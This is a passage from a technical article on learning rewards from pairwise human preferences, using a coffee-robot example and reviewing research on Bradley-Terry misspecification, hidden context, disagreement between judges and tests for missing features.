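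The assumptions are sufficient but not necessary. If the reward is a weighted sum, for example, the data don't have to include every combination of features, only enough independent differences to determine the weights. But the third assumption only requires that suitable features exist. Training still has to find them, and the authors warn that it may learn length or formatting instead.

To test the fourth assumption, the researchers used answers scored for truthfulness and for following instructions. The simulated judge gave truthfulness a weight of ¼ and following instructions a weight of ¾. The reward model received only the text. The researchers varied the correlation between the two scores in the training data, then tested the model on similar data and on data where the correlation was negative.

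| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on similar data barely changes, so the usual test would miss most of the problem. The correlation is 0.63 across the full source dataset, so this is a realistic concern. The training correlation accounts for only part of the gap, which is 4.8 points when the correlation is zero and grows to 9.8.

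The second assumption fails when people write the prompts themselves. Doctors may both ask more technical questions and prefer more technical answers, so a model could wrongly infer that everyone reading an answer to a technical question wants jargon. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied a dataset in which one group of prompts came with judgments of helpfulness and another with judgments of harmlessness. They told the models which goal each judgment served. When each prompt group always came with the same goal, three model designs scored just under 55% on mismatched cases, such as judging the helpfulness of answers to prompts from the harmlessness group.

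Breaking the link in some of the training data helped every design. The best one had a separate output for each goal and penalized features that let a second network guess the goal. But this requires knowing each judge's goal, which ordinary preference data don't record. The authors conclude that changes to the network have limited benefit, and that researchers should deliberately vary the features of the answers they show people.

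Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) note in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* that collecting more data from automated judges doesn't solve the earlier problem, because if a judge favours long answers and no unbiased labels exist, extra judgments only make the biased estimate more precise.

### Looking inside the learned features

Someone who could read the learned features might notice, before the robot starts spinning, that the reward depends on joint speed. But a network's features are hard to read because they are long lists of numbers without names.

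Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, try to split human preferences into meaningful parts. For each comparison, they subtract the features of the rejected answer from those of the chosen one. They then apply principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which these differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. Each direction can serve as the weights of a linear reward, which they call a head. For a new user, the method combines the heads, giving more weight to those that best predict a small set of that user's comparisons.

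They analysed 550,000 comparisons and tested the first 100 heads on questions about particular qualities. With features from a reward model based on Gemma 2B, one head predicted which answer was more humorous 96% of the time, compared with 69% for a single reward trained in the usual way. The same head scored 80% on user-friendliness, compared with 51% for the single reward. These are the best scores among the 100 heads, selected using the test questions themselves, and some categories had little more than 80 questions. If all 100 heads had guessed at random, the best would have scored about 64% on a test of that size, so picking the best of many guesses doesn't explain the result, but the scores are probably somewhat inflated.

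It is less clear that the heads represent preferences. Luo and colleagues derive a link between principal components and the Bradley-Terry loss but leave the sign of a constant open. Near zero, 1 − σ(z) is approximately ½ − z/4, so the constant is −¼. With a negative constant, the only solution to their equation sets every weight to zero. The method also subtracts the average difference between chosen and rejected answers, where a shared preference would show up most directly. Reversing every label would produce the same components.

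The components are therefore better understood as describing how the answers in a pair tend to differ. The user's own comparisons then show which differences she cares about. The components are still useful because they reduce thousands of numbers to a few directions that people can inspect.

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a large dictionary of directions and reconstructs each embedding from only a few of them. Unlike principal components, these directions don't have to be at right angles to each other, and there can be more of them than there are numbers in the embedding. A person or a language model can read the examples where a direction is strongest and write a description of it, such as "gives a numbered list". When the directions are used as features in a Bradley-Terry fit, each weight comes with a description that somebody can check. The description is still a guess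 from examples, and it may fit only some of the cases in which the direction appears.

Both methods depend on variation in the data. If every path with a wide clearance crosses the laptop, the two properties always change together, and either method is likely to return one direction for both. An inspector who looks at the examples may notice the laptop and ask for comparisons that separate clearance from crossing it. But if the laptop is in the same place throughout and no path in the data goes near it, no two paths differ in whether they cross it. She then has no direction to inspect, and the problem will go unnoticed until the robot carries coffee over the laptop.

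## Fourth view: change the preference model

The first three views differ about features but share a model of choice, in which each outcome has one true reward and people's answers reflect that reward with logistic noise. The fourth view is that this model is wrong. Suppose ten people share the coffee robot, and six of them don't mind a cup passing over a laptop but four do. No single reward explains all their answers, even if we measure more features of the paths.

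### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses *hidden context* to mean anything that affects a judge's answer but is absent from the learner's input. This includes missing features, but also who is judging and what instructions they had. The paper's example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about grants for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants out. This helps the majority slightly but badly hurts the students who need the money.

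They prove that in such cases Bradley-Terry learning ranks options by their *Borda count*, which is the average chance that people choose an option over each of the others. The name comes from a voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below. The proof assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and a model that can give each option any score. In that case, the fit stops changing when every option a satisfies

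Σ_c σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ_c P(a over c)

where c runs over the other options. The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for a, and the right side is the actual number. Predicted wins rise with an option's score, so the options that win more often must have higher scores.

All ten people who share the robot have the original weights of −1 on minutes and +2 on clearance, but only four have the weight of −3 on crossing the laptop. Nobody makes mistakes. A new path, E, takes two minutes along the table edge.

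| Path | Minutes | Clearance | Over laptop | Reward for six people | Reward for four people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −3 | −1.2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1.0 |
| E | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −2.0 |

B has the highest average reward. But if the robot asks only about A and B, six in ten people choose A, and the learned reward is higher for A than for B by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

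If the robot also asks about E, the order of A and B changes. A beats each of the other paths 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 0.60. B beats A 40% of the time and E every time, so its count is 0.70. E's count is 0.20. B's fitted reward is now about 0.31 higher than A's, although people's preferences between A and B have not changed. The robot correctly ranks B above A only because the comparisons include E, a bad option.

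The six people can put A back on top by falsely claiming to prefer E to B. The counts then become 0.60 for A, 0.50 for E and 0.40 for B. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that voting theorists have long known about this incentive to misreport, and that people who label data for a language model could have it too.

Borda count can also disagree with average reward when every pairwise majority agrees with average reward. In an example from the same paper, 60% of judges value option a at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90% value b at 3 and the rest value it at 1, and everyone values c at 2. Option a has the highest average, and 60% of judges prefer it to either alternative. But 90% prefer b to c, which gives b the highest Borda count.

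The difficulty arises because a consistent judge's answers don't show how strongly she feels. The four people would give the same answers if crossing the laptop lowered their reward by 30 instead of 3. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no learning method can always recover the order of average rewards from such data. For example, b is better on average if half the judges value it at 3 more than a and half at 1 less, but worse if half value it at 1 more and half at 3 less. In both cases, half of the answers favour b.

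A designer who intends to maximise average reward should know that Bradley-Terry learning may not do so. Average reward isn't necessarily the right standard, though, because it gives the most weight to whoever has the most extreme preferences, which the researchers warn could be quite dangerous.

### Learning a distribution of scores

The remedy they propose, distributional preference learning, gives each option a range of scores. One version learns a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each option, and assumes that a judge compares one random draw from each:

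P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so this is Thurstone's model with a separate noise level for every option. A second, categorical version spreads probability over ten evenly spaced scores. The spread represents disagreement between contexts. Unlike the width of a posterior, it doesn't shrink to zero with more data.

With the three paths above, the mean-and-variance version can fit the answers almost perfectly by giving A a wide spread and the other two very narrow ones. A then has the highest mean, so a robot that ranks paths by mean still picks the wrong one. But A also has by far the lowest bottom percentile, and a robot that ranks by bottom percentile would choose B.

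Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both versions on language models. They trained reward models with 7 billion parameters on comparisons of chatbot answers. Half of the labels recorded which answer was more helpful, and half recorded which was less harmful, but the reward models' input didn't indicate which standard applied. The test used 187 pairs of answers, each with one safe answer and one harmful one, to *jailbreak* prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful. The jailbreak rate is how often the reward model scored the harmful answer higher.

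| Reward model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by bottom percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
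| Categorical, ranked by bottom percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a distribution did not help by itself, and the jailbreak rate rose. The benefit came from ranking by the bottom percentile, which cut the number of harmful choices from 47 to 25 but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two points. The models' scores also showed that something was missing. In the mean-and-variance version, the answers' visible content explained 89% of the variation in scores with helpfulness labels and 77% with harmlessness labels, but only 53% with both.

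However, the researchers had to hide the context themselves. In the original dataset, most of the harmful requests came with harmlessness labels, so a reward model could infer the standard from the prompt. To prevent this, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. When GPT-3.5 applied the *same* standard as the original judges, it agreed with them only 63% of the time, so the relabelling probably added ordinary noise too. The experiment is good evidence that the method can find hidden context, but it doesn't show how much hidden context normal preference data contain.

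Ranking by the bottom percentile also penalises any answer that people disagree about. That is sensible for harmful requests, but it would probably lead the college chatbot to leave out the grants. And the formula treats the two scores as independent draws, so it wrongly predicts erratic choices between two paths that both cross the laptop.

### Separate rewards for different judges

If the data record who gave each answer, the robot can learn a reward for each person. But learning every reward from scratch would take a lot of answers. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, assume that people's tastes are mixtures of a few typical ones. In one version of their method, judge i's reward for answer y to prompt x is

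rᵢ(x, y) = f(y) · (wᵢ₁g₁(x) + … + wᵢₖgₖ(x))

where f is a network that describes the answer, g₁ to gₖ are k typical tastes, and judge i's weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. Everyone's answers help to train f and the typical tastes. For a new judge, the method only has to estimate the k weights.

PAL was tested on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The baselines were DPO, which learns one set of preferences for everybody, and P-DPO, an earlier personalised version of DPO. PAL was given ten comparisons from each new judge.

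| Method | Accuracy, judges in the training data | Accuracy, new judges |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| P-DPO, separate settings for each judge | 91.0% | 55.3% |
| PAL, two typical tastes | 92.8% | 91.6% |

The result for new judges is impressive, but the test was easy because the judges' preferences were artificial. The majority always preferred the longer summary, and the minority always preferred the shorter one. Two typical tastes are therefore enough to describe the data, and even a few answers show which group a judge is in. On a dataset of people's choices between generated images, PAL beat the previous best reward model by only 2 to 2.5%.

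PAL would suit the ten people who share the robot, since two typical tastes describe them completely. But it wouldn't help the original owner, who dislikes having cups over her laptop and doesn't always leave it on the table. She is the same person whether or not the laptop is there, so her identity doesn't explain why her answers change.

### Preferences that go in circles

Some patterns of choice don't fit any reward function. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, give the example of someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples. A group can have circular preferences even if each member is consistent. Suppose three judges rank three paths as follows:

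- first judge: A, B, C
- second judge: B, C, A
- third judge: C, A, B

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. To match these majorities, a Bradley-Terry reward would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. The best fit gives all three paths the same reward, so it predicts that the majority choice in each pair wins half the time instead of two thirds of the time.

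One alternative is to drop the reward and predict the choice directly. According to Zhang and colleagues, Munos and colleagues did this in 2023 by having a language model read a text with two summaries of it and output which summary is better. Such a model can represent circular preferences, but comparing K answers with each other takes on the order of K² runs. Its output can also change when the two summaries swap places.

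Zhang and colleagues avoid both problems by giving each answer a short vector. In the simplest case, the vector has two entries, v₁ and v₂, and

log odds of A over B = v₁(A)v₂(B) − v₂(A)v₁(B)

Swapping A and B reverses the sign, so the order in which the model receives them doesn't matter. If v₂ is 1 for every answer, the right side becomes v₁(A) − v₁(B), which is the Bradley-Terry model with v₁ as the reward. Three vectors of length 0.89, spaced 120 degrees apart, produce the circle above, with each answer beating the next with probability two thirds. With more components per vector, the right side becomes a sum of several such terms and can represent any table of pairwise log odds. The language model runs only once per answer, and the remaining arithmetic takes little compute.

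This model was almost always right on a test of circular preferences, while a Bradley-Terry reward did no better than guessing. The researchers built that test themselves, and the result follows almost directly from the mathematics. It doesn't show that people's preferences are often circular. The researchers also report that the model consistently beat Bradley-Terry rewards on RewardBench, a standard set of tests for reward models. That result is more relevant to ordinary use.

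Without a reward, the trained system's goal is less obvious. Munos and colleagues look for a policy whose answers people would choose as often as possible over those of its strongest rival. For the three paths, this policy takes each one a third of the time, so no rival would win more than half of the comparisons.

### When a linear reward reverses a unanimous preference

Voting theorists judge rules for combining preferences by whether they satisfy minimum standards called axioms. One axiom, *Pareto optimality*, requires a to rank higher than b if every judge prefers a to b. Another, *pairwise majority consistency*, requires the rule to produce the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if one exists. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove that fitting a linear reward with the Bradley-Terry loss can violate both, even when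 each judge's own preferences follow a linear reward.

This example adapts a simpler construction from Hollender and Kraiczy's *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026). Three judges compare every pair among four paths and make no mistakes. Two care only about speed, and the third cares only about clearance.

| Path | Seconds | Clearance (cm) | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
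| W | 90 | 60 | 0 |
| X | 89 | 61 | −0.01 |
| Y | 80 | 30 | 0.46 |
| Z | 30 | 10 | 0.87 |

X is both faster and further from the edge than W, so all three judges prefer it. The fitted reward nevertheless puts W slightly ahead, because it gives only about +0.003 to each second saved and about −0.014 to each centimetre of clearance, although none of the judges dislikes clearance.

The fit goes wrong because its weights are chosen to match how often each path wins. Y and Z both beat W two thirds of the time, so their rewards should exceed W's by similar amounts. But Z saves 60 seconds and Y saves only 10, so a reward for speed alone would make Z's lead over W six times as large as Y's. A negative weight on clearance brings the two leads closer together. It also reverses the order of W and X, but this hardly affects the fit, because W and X have nearly identical features. Only very large weights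 could account for everyone preferring X to W, and they would ruin the predictions for the other pairs. Hollender and Kraiczy describe this as a limited budget. Disagreement between judges keeps the weights small, and comparisons with large feature differences have the most influence on their values.

If the model could give each path its own score, it would rank X above W. Ge and colleagues note that earlier work proved Pareto optimality for unrestricted Bradley-Terry rewards. But Hollender and Kraiczy show that the best fit can still reverse a unanimous preference when the model is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a network with one hidden layer and limits on its size and weights. The datasets they construct to prove this place the options very carefully and must be larger for more flexible models, so we can't infer from the theorems how often real reward models make this mistake.

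They also find a way to prevent this. If the feature differences point in all directions equally often and have the same length, the best linear reward always respects unanimous preferences, as long as at least two judges differ. Real comparisons won't be spread so evenly, but it is easy to rescale their feature differences to the same length. In the four-path example, this is enough to make both weights positive. Majority consistency can still fail under these conditions, though Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that majority consistency is always desirable. With groups of 51% and 49%, it would require the reward to follow the larger group entirely.

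Ge and colleagues propose a different way to choose the ranking. Their rule fills the positions from the top, each time picking the option that beats the most others by majority vote, among those that a linear reward could put there without reversing a unanimous preference. The rule satisfies both axioms, but its guarantee depends on every judge's ranking being linear in the known features, and a missing feature could easily make that false.

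Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop this assumption and measure how far a linear reward has to bend. (They also report that the proof by Ge and his co-authors contains an incorrect weight vector, which is possible to correct.) They add a separate correction, called slack, to each option's linear reward:

r(c) = w·φ(c) + ε(c)

They then find the smallest total slack needed to put every unanimous and majority pair in the right order by at least a fixed margin. When majorities form a cycle, the method drops some of the majority pairs but keeps the unanimous ones. The four paths above need no slack if the margin is small, because a linear reward for speed alone orders every pair correctly. The Bradley-Terry fit did not find such a reward.

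Slack doesn't help with new outcomes, because they have no computed correction. A second version of the method therefore also penalises the linear part for each pair it gets wrong. Nasipuri and colleagues tested it on data in which groups of five people had ranked four statements written by a language model. They sampled 500 groups at a time and described each statement with 768 features.

| Pairs reversed by the linear reward | Bradley-Terry fit | Second slack method |
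|---|---|---|
| Unanimous pairs | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Other majority pairs | 22.7% | 1.7% |
| All | 17.5% | 1.4% |

The total slack was about 0.0025, which is large relative to the required margin of 0.00001. A reward made entirely of slack would have needed at most 0.02, so a linear reward explains these data largely but not fully.

The comparison favours the slack method because it counts mistakes on the same pairs used to fit the method. Each group of four statements has three independent differences, so the 500 groups provide 1,500 differences for fitting 768 weights. With that much freedom, a method designed to get these pairs right should do well on them. A fairer test would check whether its weights also rank new statements better.

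### When the right order is enough

Defenders of the Bradley-Terry model can reply that an order-consistent reward, one that ranks outcomes correctly, is enough for picking the best of several answers, so the model doesn't have to describe people accurately.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a result that supports this reply. If the differences between judges' rewards for an option and that option's average reward are independent between options and have the same distribution for all of them, then under mild conditions the learned order matches the order of average rewards. This holds for normal or uniform noise as well as logistic noise, so the exact shape of the curve is a poor reason to abandon the model.

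The ten people who share the robot don't meet this condition, because they disagree about A but agree completely about B and E. Hidden context will often violate the condition in this way, since people tend to disagree about some outcomes much more than others. The result also assumes that every pair is compared equally often and that the reward can take any value for each option. The four-path example shows that a linear reward can get the order wrong even when all the judges agree about a pair.

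The reply is therefore strongest when the judges want roughly the same thing, their mistakes are similar across options, and the reward model is flexible enough to represent their ranking. If the group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, there is no correct ranking to learn.

Changing the preference model doesn't remove the need for the missing feature either. If the robot measures only time and clearance, it still can't tell path A from path D, which goes round the laptop. Distributional learning gives both paths the same range of scores, PAL gives them the same score for each judge, and the model by Zhang and colleagues gives them the same vector.

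## Whether comparisons can separate error, disagreement and missing features

Suppose the cup's owner picks path B when the robot predicted she would pick path A. On the first view, the robot should give that choice less weight. On the second and third, the choice is a clue to a missing feature. On the fourth, it may reflect a taste that other users don't share. Each explanation is probably right about some choices, so designers need data to tell which one applies to a given choice.

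Single anonymous choices can't separate error, disagreement and missing features. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that such data determine only how often people choose each option. If 73% of answers favour A over B, the judges may waver between the two, or they may have fixed but different tastes, as in McFadden's example of the bicycle and the pony. Or 46% of the judges may firmly prefer A, while the other 54% have no preference and pick at random because they can't report a tie. For any two of these explanations, a test that uses only the answers will be wrong at least half the time under one of them.

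### Repeating and varying the question

A designer can learn more by showing the same pair to the same judge again, showing it to several judges, or making new pairs that differ in one suspected property, because error, disagreement and missing features should produce different results in these tests.

| Explanation | Same pair, same judge | Same pair, several judges | New pair that differs only in crossing the laptop |
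|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | She contradicts herself | They disagree as often as one judge does with herself | Even split |
| Different tastes | She repeats her answer | They disagree more often than that | Some judges lean one way and others don't |
| Missing feature that everyone cares about | She repeats her answer | They agree | Nearly everyone avoids the laptop |

In comparison data, people who have no preference and pick at random look like people who choose the wrong option by mistake. Saravanan and colleagues show that a "no preference" button solves this problem, because it directly measures the share of people who have no preference.

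To compare the first two designs, count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and write m for a judge's average answer. If she answers afresh each time, the product of her two answers averages m². For two different judges, the product averages μ², where μ is the average of m over all judges. When the product averages c, the answers disagree (1 − c)/2 of the time. Therefore

disagreement between judges − disagreement with oneself = (average of m² − μ²) / 2

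The right side is half the variance of m, so it is zero if all judges have the same tendency.

Suppose a large group splits six to four over the laptop, like the ten people who share the robot, but their choices now contain Bradley-Terry noise. The majority pick A over B 73% of the time, and the minority 12% of the time. A wins 49% of all comparisons, so the group looks indifferent. But when the same person answers twice, the two answers differ only 32% of the time on average, while answers from two different people differ 50% of the time. If everyone really were indifferent, both rates would be 50%. With 200 pairs of answers of each kind, the estimate of this 18-point gap would have a standard error of about five points.

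Saravanan and colleagues propose a rule that decides, for each question, whether to remove noise, personalise or ask for more information. Formally guaranteeing the right decision takes far more data than the rule needed in their simulations. In their synthetic tests, the quantities the rule uses were at least 0.13 from its thresholds. With that margin, their bound requires about 9,100 repeated pairs of answers and 36,000 single answers to guarantee the right decision on one question with 95% probability. In the simulations, the rule reliably made the right decisions with at most 64 repeats, 64 answers with a "no preference" option and 512 ordinary answers per question.

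The same arithmetic can detect a missing feature if we replace judges with pairs. Suppose the visible reward difference is 2, and whether a path crosses the laptop is independent of the visible features. If the robot repeats a pair, the owner contradicts herself 21% of the time on average. If it shows her two different pairs that look the same to it, her answers differ 35% of the time. The extra 14 points or so come from something the robot doesn't measure. To rule out a nonlinear reward as the explanation, the pairs should match on both paths' visible features, not only on the difference between them.

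A judge who remembers her first answer may repeat it to be consistent, which would make slips look like stable preferences. Spacing out the repeated questions and swapping the two sides of the screen would help. Conversely, if the owner takes her laptop to work between the two questions, she may have a good reason to change her answer, and the robot will count the change as a slip.

An agreement rate between judges is therefore hard to interpret without a rate of self-agreement. In the experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues, GPT-3.5 agreed with the original judges 63% of the time. If those judges would agree with themselves 95% of the time, most of the disagreement is stable, but if they would do so only 63% of the time, GPT-3.5 matches their answers as well as they would themselves. *Diverging Preferences* (2025), which Saravanan and colleagues cite, found that disagreements in preference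 data often come from vague tasks, response style or refusals. Judges would probably repeat many of those answers, so we should expect some of the disagreement to be stable, but we can't tell how much from this finding.

The third design is the only one that can show *which* feature is missing. Paths A and D differ only in whether they cross the laptop. If the owner didn't care about the laptop, she would pick each path half the time, and the probability of her choosing D in at least nine of ten comparisons would be 0.01. With her actual preferences, that probability is 0.92, so ten answers are usually enough to show that she cares about the laptop.

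However, somebody has to suspect the laptop first. It can also be hard to change one property alone. For example, shortening a chatbot's answer may remove something useful.

### Testing whether the features fit

A lack-of-fit test can find evidence of a missing feature before anyone has proposed what that feature might be. It compares two Bradley-Terry models of the same answers. One gives every path its own free score, and the other computes each path's score from its known features. If the known features include everything that matters, and the reward is linear in them, the free scores should fit only slightly better.

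With m paths and k features, there are m − 1 free scores to estimate (because the overall level is arbitrary) and k weights. Write ℓ for the log-likelihood of each fitted model. The test statistic is

G = 2 × (ℓ(free scores) − ℓ(features))

When the feature model is correct and there are enough answers, G approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with m − 1 − k degrees of freedom, so ordinary Bradley-Terry noise produces no gap beyond chance.

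Suppose paths A, B, C and D have true rewards of −3, −1, −1 and 0. The two-feature model must give A and D the same score, but their free scores can differ. With ten answers on each of the six pairs, G would be roughly 27. If the two features were enough, G would exceed 3.8 only one time in twenty.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the expected Bradley-Terry loss is a constant plus the average distance between the true choice probabilities and the model's, weighted by how often each pair appears. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution predicts another. The constant is the same for both models, so it cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other. With plenty of data, the gap in log-likelihood per answer is therefore how much further the feature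 model is from the judge's real choice probabilities than the other model is.

The number of comparisons the test needs depends mostly on how much the missing feature matters. Let s be the standard deviation of the part of the true reward differences that the visible features can't reproduce. When s is small, a rough formula for the total number of comparisons is

N ≈ λ / (p(1 − p) × s²)

where p is a typical choice probability. For an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level, λ is about 8 with one degree of freedom, 16 with ten and 40 with a hundred. Suppose there are 100 paths and two features, p(1 − p) is about 0.2, and s is 0.5. The test then needs about 800 comparisons, so each path appears about 16 times. Halving s raises the total to 3,200.

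This test doesn't work on most language-model datasets because most answers appear in only one comparison. A model with free scores can then fit perfectly by scoring every winner infinitely far above its loser, whether or not a feature is missing. A designer would have to reuse a smaller set of answers across many comparisons. If the data are still sparse, simulating choices from the fitted feature model to see how large G gets by chance is safer than relying on the chi-squared distribution.

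A large G can have causes other than a missing feature. The reward could depend nonlinearly on the known features, or judges could disagree. Some kinds of label error also produce a gap. Suppose the owner cares only about clearance, three paths have true rewards of 0, 1 and 7, and she answers a tenth of questions at random. The best-fitting free scores are 0, 0.80 and 3.38, because the lapses limit how often the best path can win. A reward proportional to clearance must make the third score seven times the second, so it can't match these scores. Using the lapse likelihood for both models, with the right lapse rate, removes this gap.

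A second test can narrow down the cause by comparing the free scores with a model that gives every *pair* its own probability. A missing property of the paths or a nonlinear reward doesn't affect this test, because the free scores can account for either. Lapses, circular preferences and disagreement between judges can each make the free scores fail it. But the test requires repeated answers on the same pairs, and 100 paths make 4,950 pairs, so it is practical only for a small set of paths.

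Neither test can detect a missing feature that a visible feature perfectly predicts, because the visible feature's weight then includes the missing feature's effect and the free scores fit no better.

Pukdee and colleagues propose a different check, which tests whether the winning and losing answers to a prompt are statistically independent. They prove that if the answers are independent, a Bradley-Terry model can represent the choice probabilities. But the converse guarantees only that if a Bradley-Terry model fits, *some* dataset with the same choice probabilities has independent winners and losers. In ordinary data, when the losing answer is good, the winning answer is usually even better, so the two are dependent even when the model is exactly right. A test for independence could therefore raise many false alarms.

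Learned rewards can stabilize even when the model fits poorly. In a simulation, Pukdee and colleagues learned rewards from up to 131,072 comparisons, both when the data followed a Bradley-Terry model and when they did not. The rewards stabilized in both cases, but the average error in the predicted probabilities fell to 2.8 percentage points when the model was right and was still 6.6 points when it was wrong.

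### How the result depends on the sampled pairs

When the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, its rewards partly reflect which pairs the designer chose to show. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko et al., 2024) proves this for a model that can give each option any score. The best fit makes each option's predicted average win rate equal the observed one. This resembles the Borda count, except that the average depends on how often each rival appears in the sample. If the model gets a pair wrong, showing one of those two options more often gives the error more weight. The predicted and observed averages then no longer match, so the rewards must change. For every misspecified model, some other way of sampling the same options therefore leads to different rewards.

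For the ten people who share the robot, adding path E to the comparisons moved B above A, but this result depends on how often E appears. Suppose the robot draws both paths in each comparison at random, with A and B drawn equally often. The fitted reward then ranks A above B if E makes up less than 20% of the draws, and B above A if E makes up more.

Including E more often happens to help here, but *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example in which an extra option makes the ranking wrong. Two equally large groups disagree about answers 1 and 2, and answer 2 has the higher average reward. Direct preference optimisation ranks these two correctly at first, but ranks answer 1 first once the data include a third answer that neither group likes best.

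Munos and colleagues see this as a reason to predict choices directly, without a reward, because the target for each pair then doesn't depend on how often other pairs appear. Their theorem also suggests an easy check on an ordinary reward model, which is to give some comparisons more weight, refit the model and see whether the rewards change by more than sampling error. A change that large means the model is wrong, but the model can also be wrong in ways that a particular reweighting doesn't reveal.

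The choice of pairs matters even when the model is right, because some pairs provide little information about the comparisons that will matter later. Pukdee and colleagues measure this using what they call *connectivity*. For a linear reward, it is essentially the smallest amount by which the feature differences vary in any direction, so it is zero if clearance and crossing the laptop always change together. They trained rewards on 10,000 pairs from each of several datasets and tested them on general instructions. Two datasets about safety had low connectivity to the test and gave accuracies of 74% and 75%. A third had much higher connectivity and reached 78%, although its learned reward differences were smaller. Subject matter could explain part of the difference in accuracy, since the test wasn't mainly about safety.

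### Hidden types of judge

A designer who suspects disagreement may want to know what the different tastes are. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, show that single binary choices can't reveal this, even with infinitely many judges and known features. Their proof imagines that half the judges have weights w and the other half have exactly opposite weights, −w. For any pair with feature difference ψ, the average choice probability is

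½σ(w·ψ) + ½σ(−w·ψ) = ½

A population of completely indifferent judges gives the same result on every pair.

A single choice among three options can separate these populations. Suppose three paths take equally long and have clearances of 0, 1 and 2. Half the judges give clearance a weight of +2 and the other half −2. Under the three-option version of the Bradley-Terry model, which makes each choice probability proportional to exp(reward), the judges as a whole choose each extreme path 44% of the time and the middle one 12%. Indifferent judges would choose each path a third of the time. The middle path is chosen less often because each group prefers one of the extremes.

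Fox and colleagues (2012) proved the general theorem, which Chidambaram and colleagues restate: choices among three or more options determine the full distribution of weights, even if each judge answers only once. The theorem holds if the reward is linear in known features, the features vary enough, judges' tastes are unrelated to the options they see, and the distribution of weights does not have extremely heavy tails.

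Chidambaram and colleagues tested this with simulated users who had one of three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each user answered one question. Their method sorts users into types and trains a language model for each type. The table shows how accurately the best of these models predicted each personality's choices.

| Training data | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
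|---|---|---|---|
| Choices between two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Choices among three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| True personalities known, with plenty of data | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

The third option helped with the two opposite personalities, as the theory predicts, but the results were still far below those with known personalities. Personalities can be hard to learn even when unlimited data would identify them.

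Asking each judge to make many varied binary choices would also work. According to Chidambaram and colleagues, the number of choices per judge must grow with the number of weights, which could make this impractical for a large reward model. Repeating a single pair takes fewer choices and would at least reveal that the two opposite groups exist, since judges would agree with their own earlier answers more often than with each other's. But it wouldn't determine the full range of tastes.

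The theorem for three options is less useful when a feature is missing. Suppose each person answers once. If four in ten people in a group dislike paths that carry cups over a laptop, the group's choices among three paths can look exactly like those of a group in which everyone dislikes such paths but a laptop is on the table only 40% of the time. The theorem therefore can't distinguish differences between people from differences between situations. That would require data that link several answers from the same person or record where the laptop was.

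### When preferences are very strong

Even with the right model, strong preferences can make predictions fragile. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, study how the probability for one pair depends on the probabilities for two linked pairs. In the Bradley-Terry model, the odds multiply. Suppose a judge picks the first path over the second 99% of the time, and the second over the third 2% of the time. The odds of picking the first over the third are then

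(0.99 / 0.01) × (0.02 / 0.98) ≈ 2.02

which is a probability of 0.67. If the first probability is 0.995 instead of 0.99, the odds become about 4.06 and the probability rises to 0.80. At the starting point, a tiny change in the first probability changes the third about 22 times as much.

Xu and Kankanhalli prove that this multiplier can be as large as one likes when probabilities are close enough to 0 or 1. The result holds for any smooth, symmetric choice curve that rises from 0 to 1, so switching to Thurstone's model wouldn't avoid it. Their own example compares first probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.9801, for which the formula gives 0.995 and 0.50 for the third pair. (They print 0.96 instead of 0.995.)

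Even a very low rate of label error can cause such a change. If the judge's true probabilities are 0.995 and 0.02, but she answers at random on 1% of questions, the recorded probabilities will be about 0.990 and 0.025. The prediction for the third pair then falls from 0.80 to 0.72. Someone who compares this prediction with her choices could easily mistake the difference for a missing feature.

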